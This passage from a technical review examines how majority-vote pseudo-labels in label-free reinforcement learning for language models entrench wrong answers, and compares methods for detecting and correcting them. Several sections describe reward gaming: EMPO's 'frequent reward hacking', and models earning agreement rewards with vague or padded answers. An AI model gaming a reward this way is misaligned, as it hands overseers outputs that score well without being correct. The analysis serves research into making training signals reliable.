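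The two sets of figures may come from different checkpoints or different samples. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the percentages are poor estimates of how many questions TTRL damages. The damage is plausible, since Shen and colleagues documented one case and the theory predicts more such cases. As expected, it was also less common for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the MATH-500 questions. On that benchmark, 0.8% of the questions degraded for Qwen3-4B, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

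Wilson and colleagues found far less damage than Lin and colleagues did, using a related Qwen3 model of the same size. The majority answer changed from correct to wrong on hardly any of their test problems. But the model had not trained on most of these problems, so wrong labels for them could not build up, and each update used far more questions. Lin and colleagues made 30 passes through MATH-500, which gave wrong labels more chances to accumulate, and used only eight questions per batch, which gave them fewer chances to cancel out.

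The per-question histories better show when answers become fixed. On questions where the Llama model degraded or had been wrong from the start, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes on MATH-500 but almost none in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues use the term "extinction window" for the early period when the right answer can still win. It covered about the first third of training on MATH-500 and was shorter on AIME. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers selected these questions for their poor outcome. But the timing fits the example at the start of this section, where the right answer could realistically win only in the first round or two.

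TTRL-Guard, a corrective method, uses the flip rate as an early warning. The flip rate is the fraction of questions whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It typically rises early in training, then drops before the fall in accuracy becomes visible, and measuring it requires no gold answers.

A falling flip rate shows that votes are settling, but not whether they are settling on the right answer. In the example, two consecutive 64-sample votes would disagree about 44% of the time before training and about 5% after one round. These rates would be the same if the answer that started with 45% were correct.

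Lin and colleagues also track a "match rate," which they define in two ways. In their introduction, it is the fraction of questions whose majority answer is correct. In their analysis and method, it is the fraction of samples that give the majority answer, that is, the vote share. Only the second measure can guide training without gold answers, but it rises when a wrong answer takes over, while the first falls.

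### Overconfident votes and step labels

Training on majority answers makes vote share a worse guide to correctness. It treats an answer that wins with 45% of the samples as fully correct, just like one that wins with 95%. Arazo and colleagues link this kind of all-or-nothing label to overconfidence in neural networks. A filter that accepts only majority answers with a vote share of at least 60% would reject the false majority in the example before training but accept it two rounds later, at 65%, although the model has gained no evidence for it. A right answer that started at 45% would follow the same path. After ten rounds, both answers would have a vote share of 98%, so the votes could not be used to distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

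*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After 846 steps of training on majority answers to science questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 both to a question about the mass of sugar in a solution and to one about the top speed of a wheel. All samples agreed, so both answers got full marks. If the samples agree on every question, the vote share is always 100% and can't be used to rank the answers.

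Changes in vote share can still be informative. Vote shares jumped suddenly across many questions along with the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, and identical answers to unrelated questions are easy to detect. Vote shares recorded before training remain as reliable as they were when recorded. But none of these checks will find a wrong answer that gradually takes over the votes on one question.

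Step labels also get worse if researchers recompute them with the trained model. In the example, a valid first step says that $x$ must be at least 1, and a mistaken one says that $x$ must be greater than 1. Suppose that before training, 20% of the continuations from the valid step end in 3 and 80% end in 1, while 80% of those from the mistaken step end in 3. Under the formula from He and colleagues, training multiplies the odds of ending in 3 by the same factor from every prefix, and that factor is about 58 after ten rounds.

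| First step | Vote score before | Vote score after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ must be at least 1 (valid) | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| $x$ must be greater than 1 (mistaken) | 0.80 | 0.996 |

The vote scores were in the wrong order from the start. After training they are also nearly equal, so sampling ten continuations per step would rarely show a difference between them. A process reward model (PRM) trained on such labels would learn that almost every step is good.

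Gold answers would no longer fully repair the labels. The valid step now leads to the correct answer in only about 6% of continuations, down from 80%. Even a hard label, which needs just one success, would mark the step correct only about 42% of the time with eight continuations. These figures are calculated, and no published experiment seems to have measured the effect, but they suggest computing step labels with the original model, or at least a checkpoint from before the samples began to agree on everything.

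Repeated training can entrench a wrong answer even when the reasoning before it is sound. In the science questions, the model's reasoning about the sugar contained the correct mass, 68.4 grams, and its reasoning about the wheel contained the correct formula, yet both solutions ended in 0. If the model now ends in 0 from every prefix, scoring by majority vote gives every step a perfect score, while scoring against the gold answer gives every step a zero. Neither set of labels would show that the reasoning was sound until the last line.

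## Methods for detecting and correcting a wrong majority

A wrong majority is easiest to correct before training has made the samples agree. The many proposed methods differ mainly in what they use besides the vote. The simplest use only the vote counts. Others also use the model's confidence or the text of its solutions, and a few use other models, code or formal proofs.

### Methods that use only the votes

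TTRL gives the majority answer full credit even if it wins by a single vote. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, give credit to every answer according to its popularity. For each distinct answer $a_j$ they compute the GRPO update as if $a_j$ were correct, then average these updates with weights that rise with the vote share $f_j$:

$$w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_\ell g(f_\ell)},$$

where $g$ is an increasing function. Take the earlier question where the wrong answer 3 has 45% of the votes and the right answer 1 has 40%, and suppose three other answers have 5% each. TTRL gives solutions ending in 3 an advantage of 1.11 and all others −0.90, including the correct ones. If the weights simply equal the vote shares, RESTRAIN gives 0.14 to the solutions ending in 3, 0.05 to those ending in 1 and −0.54 to the rest. Training no longer punishes the right answer, but the wrong one still gains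 on it slightly, so the takeover slows down without reversing.

If no answer gets at least 3 of 16 votes, RESTRAIN also treats every solution as wrong and discourages all of them. It gives each question a fixed weight based on the original model's vote share, so the weight doesn't rise if the model later becomes overconfident.

Yu and colleagues used RESTRAIN to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO questions. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for TTRL and 51.4% for training on gold answers. The near tie with gold answers depends on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice science benchmark where RESTRAIN led by 7.2 points. On the four mathematics benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1%, below the 49.0% for gold answers but well ahead of TTRL, which averaged 40.0% and collapsed after about 50 steps.

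The penalty for low agreement matters a lot. Without it, the six-benchmark average fell to 42.1%, and skipping the low-agreement questions worked about as badly. Penalizing all the answers to those questions evidently taught the model something that skipping them did not. But a penalty two or five times as large hurt accuracy on every benchmark.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about which majorities to accept. Its method, SCRL, rewards the majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. One reason for these thresholds is that GRPO reinforces each rewarded solution more when fewer solutions are rewarded. If a fraction $f$ of the solutions get the reward, each of them has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is 1 when half the solutions agree and 3 when only a tenth do.

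When no answer qualifies, SCRL can still learn from negative labels. It penalizes answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and whose solutions the model wrote with above-average uncertainty about the next token. On AMC these negative labels were almost always correct, but high accuracy is easier to reach here because at most one answer to a question is right and most rare answers are wrong.

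On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.4% with SCRL and 2.6% with TTRL. Removing SCRL's negative labels lowered its score to 1.2%, and removing its strict thresholds lowered it to 3.9%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 8.4% is two or three correct answers. The thresholds made almost no difference on the easier AMC problems. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, SCRL did worse than TTRL (29.5% against 31.6%). The small model's answers were so scattered that SCRL kept abstaining, so the model got little positive feedback.

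Wang and colleagues distinguish population-majority bias from finite-sample variation, and their method, PC-Dr.DPO, tries to limit only the damage from finite-sample variation. It trains on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. When the vote share is low, it gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks in the desired order. These pairs need little correction, so an unstable vote produces a smaller update.

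PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, with 18 clear wins, four ties and two cases where every method collapsed. When all samples for a question agree, the method stores those solutions and trains on them again if a later vote favors a different answer. This safeguard keeps the model from forgetting a right answer, but it could also keep a unanimous wrong answer from being corrected.

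Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard to keep the right answer from disappearing during the extinction window. While the majority answer to a question keeps changing, TTRL-Guard makes smaller updates on that question and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once the majority on a contested question has settled, it skips some of the updates for that question. None of these rules depends on which answer is right, so a wrong runner-up gets the same protection as a right one.

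The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Of the other two methods, SCOPE also uses the model's confidence, and CoVerRL trains a verifier alongside the model.

| Model | TTRL | CoVerRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

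TTRL-Guard beats TTRL on all three models, although SCOPE does slightly better than TTRL-Guard on Llama. TTRL-Guard's lead over TTRL on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes mostly from the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its accuracy was 24.1% and TTRL's was 15.6%. On the other three benchmarks, the average lead was 1.4 points.

Two earlier examples show what such rules can do for a single question. In the first, the right answer, 1, has slightly fewer votes than the wrong answer, 3. In the second, the handshake problem, the right answer, 12, has 24% of the votes, and the wrong answer, 15, has 48%.

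| Method | 3 (45%) against 1 (40%) | 15 (48%) against 12 (24%) |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Rewards 3 | Rewards 15 |
| RESTRAIN | Favors 3 slightly over 1 | Favors 15 and mildly discourages 12 |
| SCRL | Rewards neither | Rewards 15 |
| TTRL-Guard | Adds a small reward for 1 while the majority keeps changing | Probably adds nothing, since 15 wins nearly every vote |

These methods can't identify the correct answer from vote counts, but they can avoid reinforcing a doubtful one. This leaves more time for training on other questions to correct the majority.

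### Confidence, similarity and rewording

The SCOPE method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights each solution's vote by the model's confidence while writing it, so solutions with the same answer can count differently. SCOPE measures confidence by how strongly the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, averaged within each step and then across steps. In the paper's illustration, a correct answer with two high-confidence votes beats a wrong one with three low-confidence votes.

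SCOPE also divides the solutions into groups and labels each group by a separate majority vote over a random resample of all the solutions. When two answers have similar vote counts, different groups can get different labels, so training can use both answers.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the share of correct labels rose from 25.4% under TTRL to 30.7% under SCOPE, so about seven in ten were still wrong. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 22.5%. Confidence weighting without the groups gave 16.7%, while the groups with ordinary votes gave 20.4%, so most of this model's gain came from spreading the reward over several answers. The confidence signal helped more with Qwen3-8B, where removing either part lowered accuracy by about five points.

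*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) also compares the text of the solutions. It links every pair of solutions that have the same answer, and the link is stronger if their wording is similar and the model was confident in both. All solutions start with equal weight. The method repeatedly shifts weight toward solutions with strong links to other heavily weighted solutions until one group dominates, and that group's answer becomes the label.

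Because each solution starts with the same weight, larger groups have a head start. Suppose $n$ solutions give the right answer, $m > n$ give the same wrong one, and the links within the two groups have strengths $c$ and $c_w$. Ignoring confidence, the right answer wins only if

$$c > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\,c_w.$$

With 26 correct solutions against 29 wrong ones, the links between the correct ones need to be 12% stronger than those between the wrong ones. With 8 against 24, they need to be 3.3 times as strong. Similar wording can't produce that large a difference, because link strength before the confidence adjustment ranges only from 0.55 to 1 in CoRE's settings, which limits the advantage from wording to at most 1.8 times.

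The smaller group also needs higher confidence to win. In Mehrish and Vascon's data, correct solutions were confident enough to cut the required ratio to about 0.29 of its original value, which brings 3.3 down to 0.95. The smaller group could then win even with no advantage in wording. But this works only if correct solutions are more confident than wrong ones. Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that the method can fail when wrong answers are overconfident, and repeated training on a false majority is likely to make them so. Similar wording is also a doubtful sign of correctness, since shared misconceptions can produce similar solutions.

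CoRE's measured benefit over majority voting is small. Across 42 combinations of seven models and six question sets, some of them overlapping, CoRE improved accuracy by 21.7 points on average and majority voting by 20.4. Using only the links or only the confidence gave about the same results as majority voting.

Self-Harmony (2025) instead looks for answers that stay popular when the model also solves a paraphrase of the question. This should remove errors caused by a particular wording, but not errors that persist when the question is reworded, as many did on the financial questions Bahuguna cites. The verifier in CoVerRL (2026) has a similar weakness if it makes the same systematic errors as the model it checks. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, CoVerRL beat TTRL by 0.4 to 3.5 points.

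### Agreement among different models

Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors often differ between models, so a second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Liu (2026) tested this in *LLMs as a Jury* with a panel of four large models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solves the question once without seeing the others' work, and their most common answer becomes the panel's answer. The first two columns of figures show the accuracy of choosing among the same 12 Qwen3-235B solutions by that model's own vote and by the panel's answer. The last column shows how often all four models gave the same wrong answer.

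| Benchmark | Qwen3-235B's own vote | Panel's answer | Same wrong answer from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

On AIME 2024 the panel found a correct solution whenever the 12 contained one. Part of the gain could come from better models on the panel, so Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from one model, at equal size and average accuracy. The mixed panels still led by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, which is four or five problems.

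The panel also did better than process reward models (PRMs) at choosing among the 12 solutions. On MATH-500, PRMs with 7 and 72 billion parameters reached 92.8% and 94.6%, both below Qwen3-235B's own vote.

Different models still fail on many of the same questions. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models of different families. Changing developers therefore helped only a little more than changing models within a family. But two models can both be wrong without giving the same answer, and the panel benefits from this. Liu estimates the probability that all $M$ models share one wrong answer as

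$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, and $s$ is the probability that a model gives the most tempting wrong answer when it is wrong. The product is the probability that all the models are wrong. For four models with 50% accuracy, this probability is 6% if their errors are independent and 26% if the correlation is 0.47. At that correlation, all four give the same wrong answer 1.6% of the time if $s$ is 0.5 and 17% of the time if $s$ is 0.9.

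A panel is much more reliable on open mathematics questions, where wrong answers vary, than on questions with a common misconception or a short list of options. When all four models in the panel agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. Some of the shared GPQA errors occurred because every model applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

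Liu also fine-tuned models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using the panel's answers as labels, and they got most of the improvement that gold answers gave. Some of this improvement probably comes from transferring knowledge from large models to small ones, as in *SPARK*, so it is weaker evidence about how the strongest models could improve using answers from models of similar strength. But the labels are fixed, so the model in training can't shift them toward the answers it already tends to give.

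### Code and formal proofs

Running code can provide evidence other than a model's output. In Liao and colleagues' T³RL method, a language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the solution counts as verified and gets $\omega$ votes instead of one. The answer with the most weighted votes becomes the label.

Suppose 29 solutions end in 3 and 26 end in the correct answer, 1, and the check verifies 2 of the solutions ending in 3 and 10 of those ending in 1. If each verified solution counts as $\omega = 5$ votes, the answer 3 gets 27 + 2 × 5 = 37 votes and the answer 1 gets 16 + 10 × 5 = 66. Unlike a vote-share filter, this weighting can replace a wrong majority answer with the correct one.

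Running a program gives an independent check only to the extent that the program doesn't copy the solution's reasoning. For the handshake problem, a program that lists every pair of guests except the couples prints 12, the correct answer. But the verifier writes its program from the solution's reasoning, so a faithful translation of the mistaken solution computes 6 × 5 / 2, prints 15 and confirms the wrong answer. Code should therefore be better at catching calculation errors than misreadings of the question.

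JURY-RL (2026) uses a majority vote to propose an answer and accepts it only if a proof checked in Lean, a proof checker, confirms it. If the formal statement matches the question, a wrong majority answer can't pass. When no proof is found, the answer may be wrong, or the system may have failed to prove a correct one. Even if the answer is wrong, the failure doesn't show which other answer is right. Checking only the majority answer is therefore a very good filter, but correcting the label would require trying the less common answers too.

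If outside evidence is very valuable, T³RL should clearly outperform methods that rely on the model's own signals. Three teams have tested their methods on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the same benchmarks. The table shows each team's accuracy with TTRL and with its own method.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE (confidence) | 16.5 → 22.5 | 48.9 → 51.2 | 72.6 → 76.9 |
| CoRE (confidence and wording) | 20.0 → 18.9 | 47.3 → 48.9 | 71.7 → 77.0 |
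| T³RL (code) | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |

SCOPE gained more than T³RL on all three benchmarks, although the setups differ and five points on AIME is only one or two problems. Average accuracy is a poor test of whether a method corrects wrong majorities, because it can also rise when the method prevents collapse or strengthens answers that were already right. It would be more informative to count how many questions each method labels correctly among those where the original vote was wrong.

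The main reason to use outside evidence is reliability. Confidence or wording can sometimes pick out a correct minority, as in SCOPE's illustration, but a confident, widely shared mistake produces the same signals as a correct answer. A check can expose such a mistake only if it doesn't tend to make the same one. By this standard, a panel of models is better than one model, a program that solves the problem independently is better than one that translates the solution, and a proof is best where the question can be stated formally.

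### Using these methods for step labels

No one seems to have trained a PRM on step labels repaired in any of these ways, but some of the methods would transfer easily. The simplest methods change or reject the target answer. SCOPE, CoRE, T³RL or a panel of models could supply the answer that continuations have to reach, with the rest of Monte Carlo labeling unchanged. SCRL's thresholds and JURY-RL's proofs could be used to select which questions to label at all. The remaining questions would be easier, however, so the PRM would be trained on few examples of the errors it most needs to recognize.

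RESTRAIN's weighting could produce softer step scores. Each step would be scored on all its continuations, weighted by the popularity of their answers, rather than only on those that reach the majority answer. In the handshake problem, the vote shares are about 48% for 15, 24% for 12 and 20% for 20. The choose-three step leads to 20.

| Second step | Gold score | Vote score | Popularity-weighted score |
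|---|---|---|---|
| Each person shakes four hands (valid) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Each person shakes five hands | 0 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Choose three people out of six | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The weighting shrinks the gap between the valid step and the popular mistake but doesn't reverse it. It also raises the score of the choose-three step, which the ordinary vote correctly put at zero. For a PRM, it may be safer to keep the ordinary scores and weight each question by a value based on the original model's vote share, as RESTRAIN also does.

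TTRL-Guard is less useful here because it reacts to labels that change during training, whereas a PRM's labels usually come from a single vote taken beforehand. SCOPE's step confidence measures how sure the model was about its next words, so it isn't a reliable label of whether a step is correct. A model that always forgets the couples will write the incorrect five-hands step with great confidence.

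Code could check individual steps as well as final answers, with a similar limitation. A program that tests each step in isolation will accept 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 because the arithmetic is correct. The five is wrong, but finding that error requires comparing the step with the question. A panel of different models could make this comparison and vote on each step, as *SPARK* does with repeated verifications from one model.

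## Answers that cannot be compared by exact match

A majority vote needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. In mathematics, a short program can apply the rule, for example by treating 0.5 and 1/2 as one answer. Free text is harder to compare because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If eight samples answer a medical question in eight different wordings, string matching gives each one vote. An arbitrary tie-break then picks a winner, and GRPO gives that solution an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven −0.38, even if all eight mean the same thing.

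### Grouping answers by meaning

The usual replacement for string matching comes from research on detecting unreliable answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Check whether two answers entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. The check includes the question, because the word "Paris" alone asserts nothing.
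3. Put answers that entail each other in one group.
4. Add up the probabilities $p(c)$ of the answers in each group $c$ and compute the entropy over groups.

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

This semantic entropy is zero when all answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings. Suppose a model gives the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, which makes the model look very uncertain. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

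Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to recognize entailment, to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group. They checked its judgments against 300 answers they had labeled by hand and found them 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% accurate on questions about a given text.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used GPT-3.5 for the entailment check. They also tested a version that sets $p(c)$ to the fraction of samples in the group, which for the largest group is the vote share. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. They caution that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, which fits the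 near-chance result that Tan and colleagues found for self-consistent errors.

### How the grouping rule changes the labels

Suppose a drug inhibits an enzyme. Of eight answers to a question about the drug's effect, three say that it inhibits the enzyme, two say that it blocks the enzyme in the liver, and three say that it activates the enzyme. Blocking the enzyme in the liver implies inhibiting it, but inhibiting it doesn't imply anything about the liver. A strict rule that requires entailment in both directions therefore gives groups of three, two and three, and a right and a wrong answer tie for first place. A loose rule that accepts entailment in either direction combines the first two groups, so inhibition wins five to three. Semantic entropy is 1.08 under the strict rule and 0.66 under the loose one.

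*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines both kinds of rule numerically. The strict mode averages the entailment probabilities in the two directions and rejects pairs that seem to contradict each other, while the loose mode takes the higher probability. If the liver answer entails the general one with probability 0.95 and the reverse probability is 0.30, the strict score is 0.625 and the loose score is 0.95. The threshold is 0.8, so only the loose mode merges the two answers.

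The choice of rule changes the pseudo-outcomes:

| Answer | Samples | Strict, tie goes to "inhibits" | Strict, tie goes to "activates" | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibits the enzyme | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocks the enzyme in the liver | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Activates the enzyme | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

It also changes the step labels, since a step's vote score is the fraction of its continuations that end in the winning answer. For example, of ten continuations from the valid step "the drug occupies the enzyme's active site", five might end in "inhibits", four in "blocks in the liver" and one in "activates". Of ten from the mistaken step "the drug speeds the enzyme up", one might end in "inhibits" and nine in "activates".

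| Step | Strict, tie goes to "inhibits" | Strict, tie goes to "activates" | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupies the active site (valid) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Speeds the enzyme up (mistaken) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Under the strict rule, the tie-break decides which steps look better in all eight solutions, because they share one target. Even if the tie goes to the right answer, a method that accepts only steps scoring above 0.5 would label the valid step wrong.

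The loose rule works better here, but not in general. If the question were where the drug acts, the liver would be the main point of the answer. If the drug actually acted in the kidneys, the loose rule would reward two answers containing a false detail. Farquhar and colleagues give a real case where strictness did harm. Asked when a television service launched, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

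Loose matching can also make the groups depend on the order of the answers. "1 October 1998" and "5 November 1998" both match "1998", but they don't match each other. If each new answer is compared only with the first answer in each group, all three end up in one group when "1998" comes first. When "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins its group and "5 November 1998" starts a second one.

Better grouping can make a large difference. Tong and colleagues grouped answers by combining exact matching, similarity between the answers' vector representations, and entailment. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73 on questions about a supplied text and from 0.83 to 0.87 on trivia questions.

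### Rewarding answers by the size of their group

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, used semantic clustering to compute a training reward. Their method, EMPO (entropy-minimized policy optimization), rewards each solution with the fraction of samples whose answers fall in the same group. Unlike TTRL, it gives partial credit to solutions in smaller groups. It also skips questions whose semantic entropy is very high or very low.

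In the drug example, the loose rule gives rewards of 0.625 and 0.375. GRPO rescales these to advantages of 0.77 and −1.29, the same as in TTRL, because there are only two groups. Under the strict rule, the "inhibits" and "activates" solutions all get an advantage of 0.58, and the two liver solutions get −1.73. EMPO doesn't need a tie-break, but here it reinforces the right and the wrong answer equally and strongly discourages the two most specific correct answers.

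For training beyond mathematics, the team used 18,000 questions from fields such as physics, economics and social science. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, five examples in the prompt | EMPO | Training on gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

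EMPO performs nearly as well as training on gold answers, but much of its gain seems to come from learning how to respond to such questions. Without any training, putting five worked examples in the prompt produced all of the gain in the 3-billion-parameter model and most of it in the two larger models. The results also provide little evidence about long answers, because the team kept only training questions with reference answers of at most 128 characters, removed questions that asked for proofs, and tested the models on multiple choice.

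The quality of the grouping was crucial. In early experiments with DeBERTa, training suffered from "frequent reward hacking" and didn't scale. It worked after the team switched to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that others had fine-tuned to check whether two answers are equivalent. The team published no figures for the failed runs and didn't describe the hacks, so it's unclear how accurate a checker has to be.

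DeBERTa's accuracy of over 90% in the earlier work is consistent with this because those answers were short, while the new ones included matrices, code and several sentences of text. A checker's errors also matter more in training than in a one-time measurement. If the checker wrongly merges one style of answer with many others, that style earns higher rewards and becomes more common, so a rare error can become frequent.

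Semantic entropy is safer when it only helps to organize training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses it to sort questions from easy to hard, but still rewards solutions for matching the gold answer. A grouping error can then misplace a question in that order, but it can't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

### Vague and padded answers

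A model can easily exploit a reward for agreement by giving vague answers. All eight answers in the example imply "The drug affects the enzyme". Under the loose rule, if the other answers are compared with this vague one, they all join its group and earn the full reward, including those that say "activates".

Two-way entailment prevents this, because "affects" doesn't entail "inhibits". But vague answers still entail each other. A model that can't reliably choose between "inhibits" and "activates" could learn to write "affects" every time and get a perfect reward. Since the vague answer is true, a checker would have to test whether an answer is specific enough for the question as well as whether it is true.

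Other scoring rules encourage answers that are too long. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trains models on open-ended medical questions using consensus rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. It reports that when each criterion could only add credit, models got higher training rewards (at least 0.78, compared with 0.75) but scored lower on medical benchmarks (49.3, compared with 51.5) than when they also lost credit for incorrect content. This is probably because longer answers touch on more criteria, even if some of what they add is unsupported.

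### Asking a model which answer is most consistent

One can also show all the answers to a language model and ask it to pick the most consistent one, instead of grouping them. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, usually with eight answers. The method nearly matched an ordinary vote where both were possible. With PaLM 2-L, its accuracy was 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% for the vote, and 37.4% on MATH, against 37.9%.

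The method also works when no two answers match. In one example, the answers are lists of names, and the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic judge rated 67.7% of the chosen PaLM 2-L answers truthful, compared with 62.1% for the model's single most likely answer.

However, the model has to count the answers itself, and it does so imperfectly. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues increased the number of answers from 8 to 16. They suggest the model has trouble with long prompts and with counting. Comparing programs may be harder still. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) describes a case where the model compared answers to a word problem step by step but, given several programs, named the most consistent one without working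 through the comparison.

For summaries of government reports, choosing the most detailed candidate worked better than choosing the most consistent one. The most consistent summary raised an overlap score with expert summaries from 38.8 to 40.2, while the most detailed raised it to 42.4. The content that most summaries share evidently leaves out material the experts considered important.

Universal self-consistency is also awkward as a source of training labels. It returns one answer without a vote share, so weak majorities cannot be identified and rejected. Rewarding the other seven answers still requires deciding which of them count as the same.

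### Voting on which of two answers is better

An open-ended question can also become a choice between two options. A generative reward model takes a request and two candidate answers, writes a critique and picks the better answer. These choices are easy to count even if the candidates are essays.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model on its own votes. In each round, the model judges a pair of answers eight times, and each vote counts as −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second. The method adds the average vote to the average label from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. In the paper's example, the current votes average −0.2 and the earlier labels average 0.5, so the sum is 0.3 and the new label favors the second answer, even though the current vote favored the first. If the sum is zero, the pair earns no reward. Judgments that match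 the label also get a small bonus if their critiques are among the most similar to the others.

The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks of preference judgments.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Current majority only (TTRL) | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

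ConsistRM beat training on human labels by about one point on both models. Using past labels makes the target harder to shift, much like the fixed labels that kept training stable for Shafayat and colleagues, but it can also preserve mistakes, since only a strong vote can change the label of a pair mislabeled in several early rounds.

A bias that most of the judgments share, such as a preference for longer answers, would decide the vote, as with *SPARK*'s two-valued verdicts. Liang and colleagues found that training reduced one such bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of its position. But the vote only shows which answer the model tends to prefer, and people may prefer the other.

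### Grouping programs by their output

Two correct programs can look completely different, but running them on the same inputs shows whether their outputs match. This requires test inputs but not the correct outputs, so it isn't an answer checker. *UCoder* (2025) assumes that correct programs agree while wrong ones fail in different ways, which is the same assumption behind voting on numbers.

Suppose a task asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list. Five of eight programs sort the list and return the second-to-last entry, and the other three remove duplicates before doing the same. All eight return 4 on the list 4, 9, 2, so that input alone doesn't distinguish them. On 5, 5, 3, the five wrong programs return 5 and the three correct ones return 3, so a majority vote selects the wrong answer.

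In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) score each program by how often its outputs match those of the other programs, so programs that differ on a rare input still raise each other's scores by matching on the rest. They used the test inputs of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, but not the correct outputs. With 64 samples per problem, choosing the program with the highest score raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 30.8% to 41.2%. For a version of the model that reasons at length, this kind of vote also beat *Semantic Voting* (2025), which scores a response by how similar its text is, on average, to the other responses.

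Training on these votes was less successful. It raised single-sample accuracy from 30.8% to at most 36.9%, below the 41.2% from voting without training. In the same run, the share of problems with at least one correct program among 64 samples fell from 48.9% to 45.0%, a drop within the margin of error. On problems left out of training, accuracy rose by about three points, also within the margin of error. Launer and colleagues attribute the limited improvement to a lack of lucky hits. Wrong programs often agreed with each other, so many of them were rewarded.

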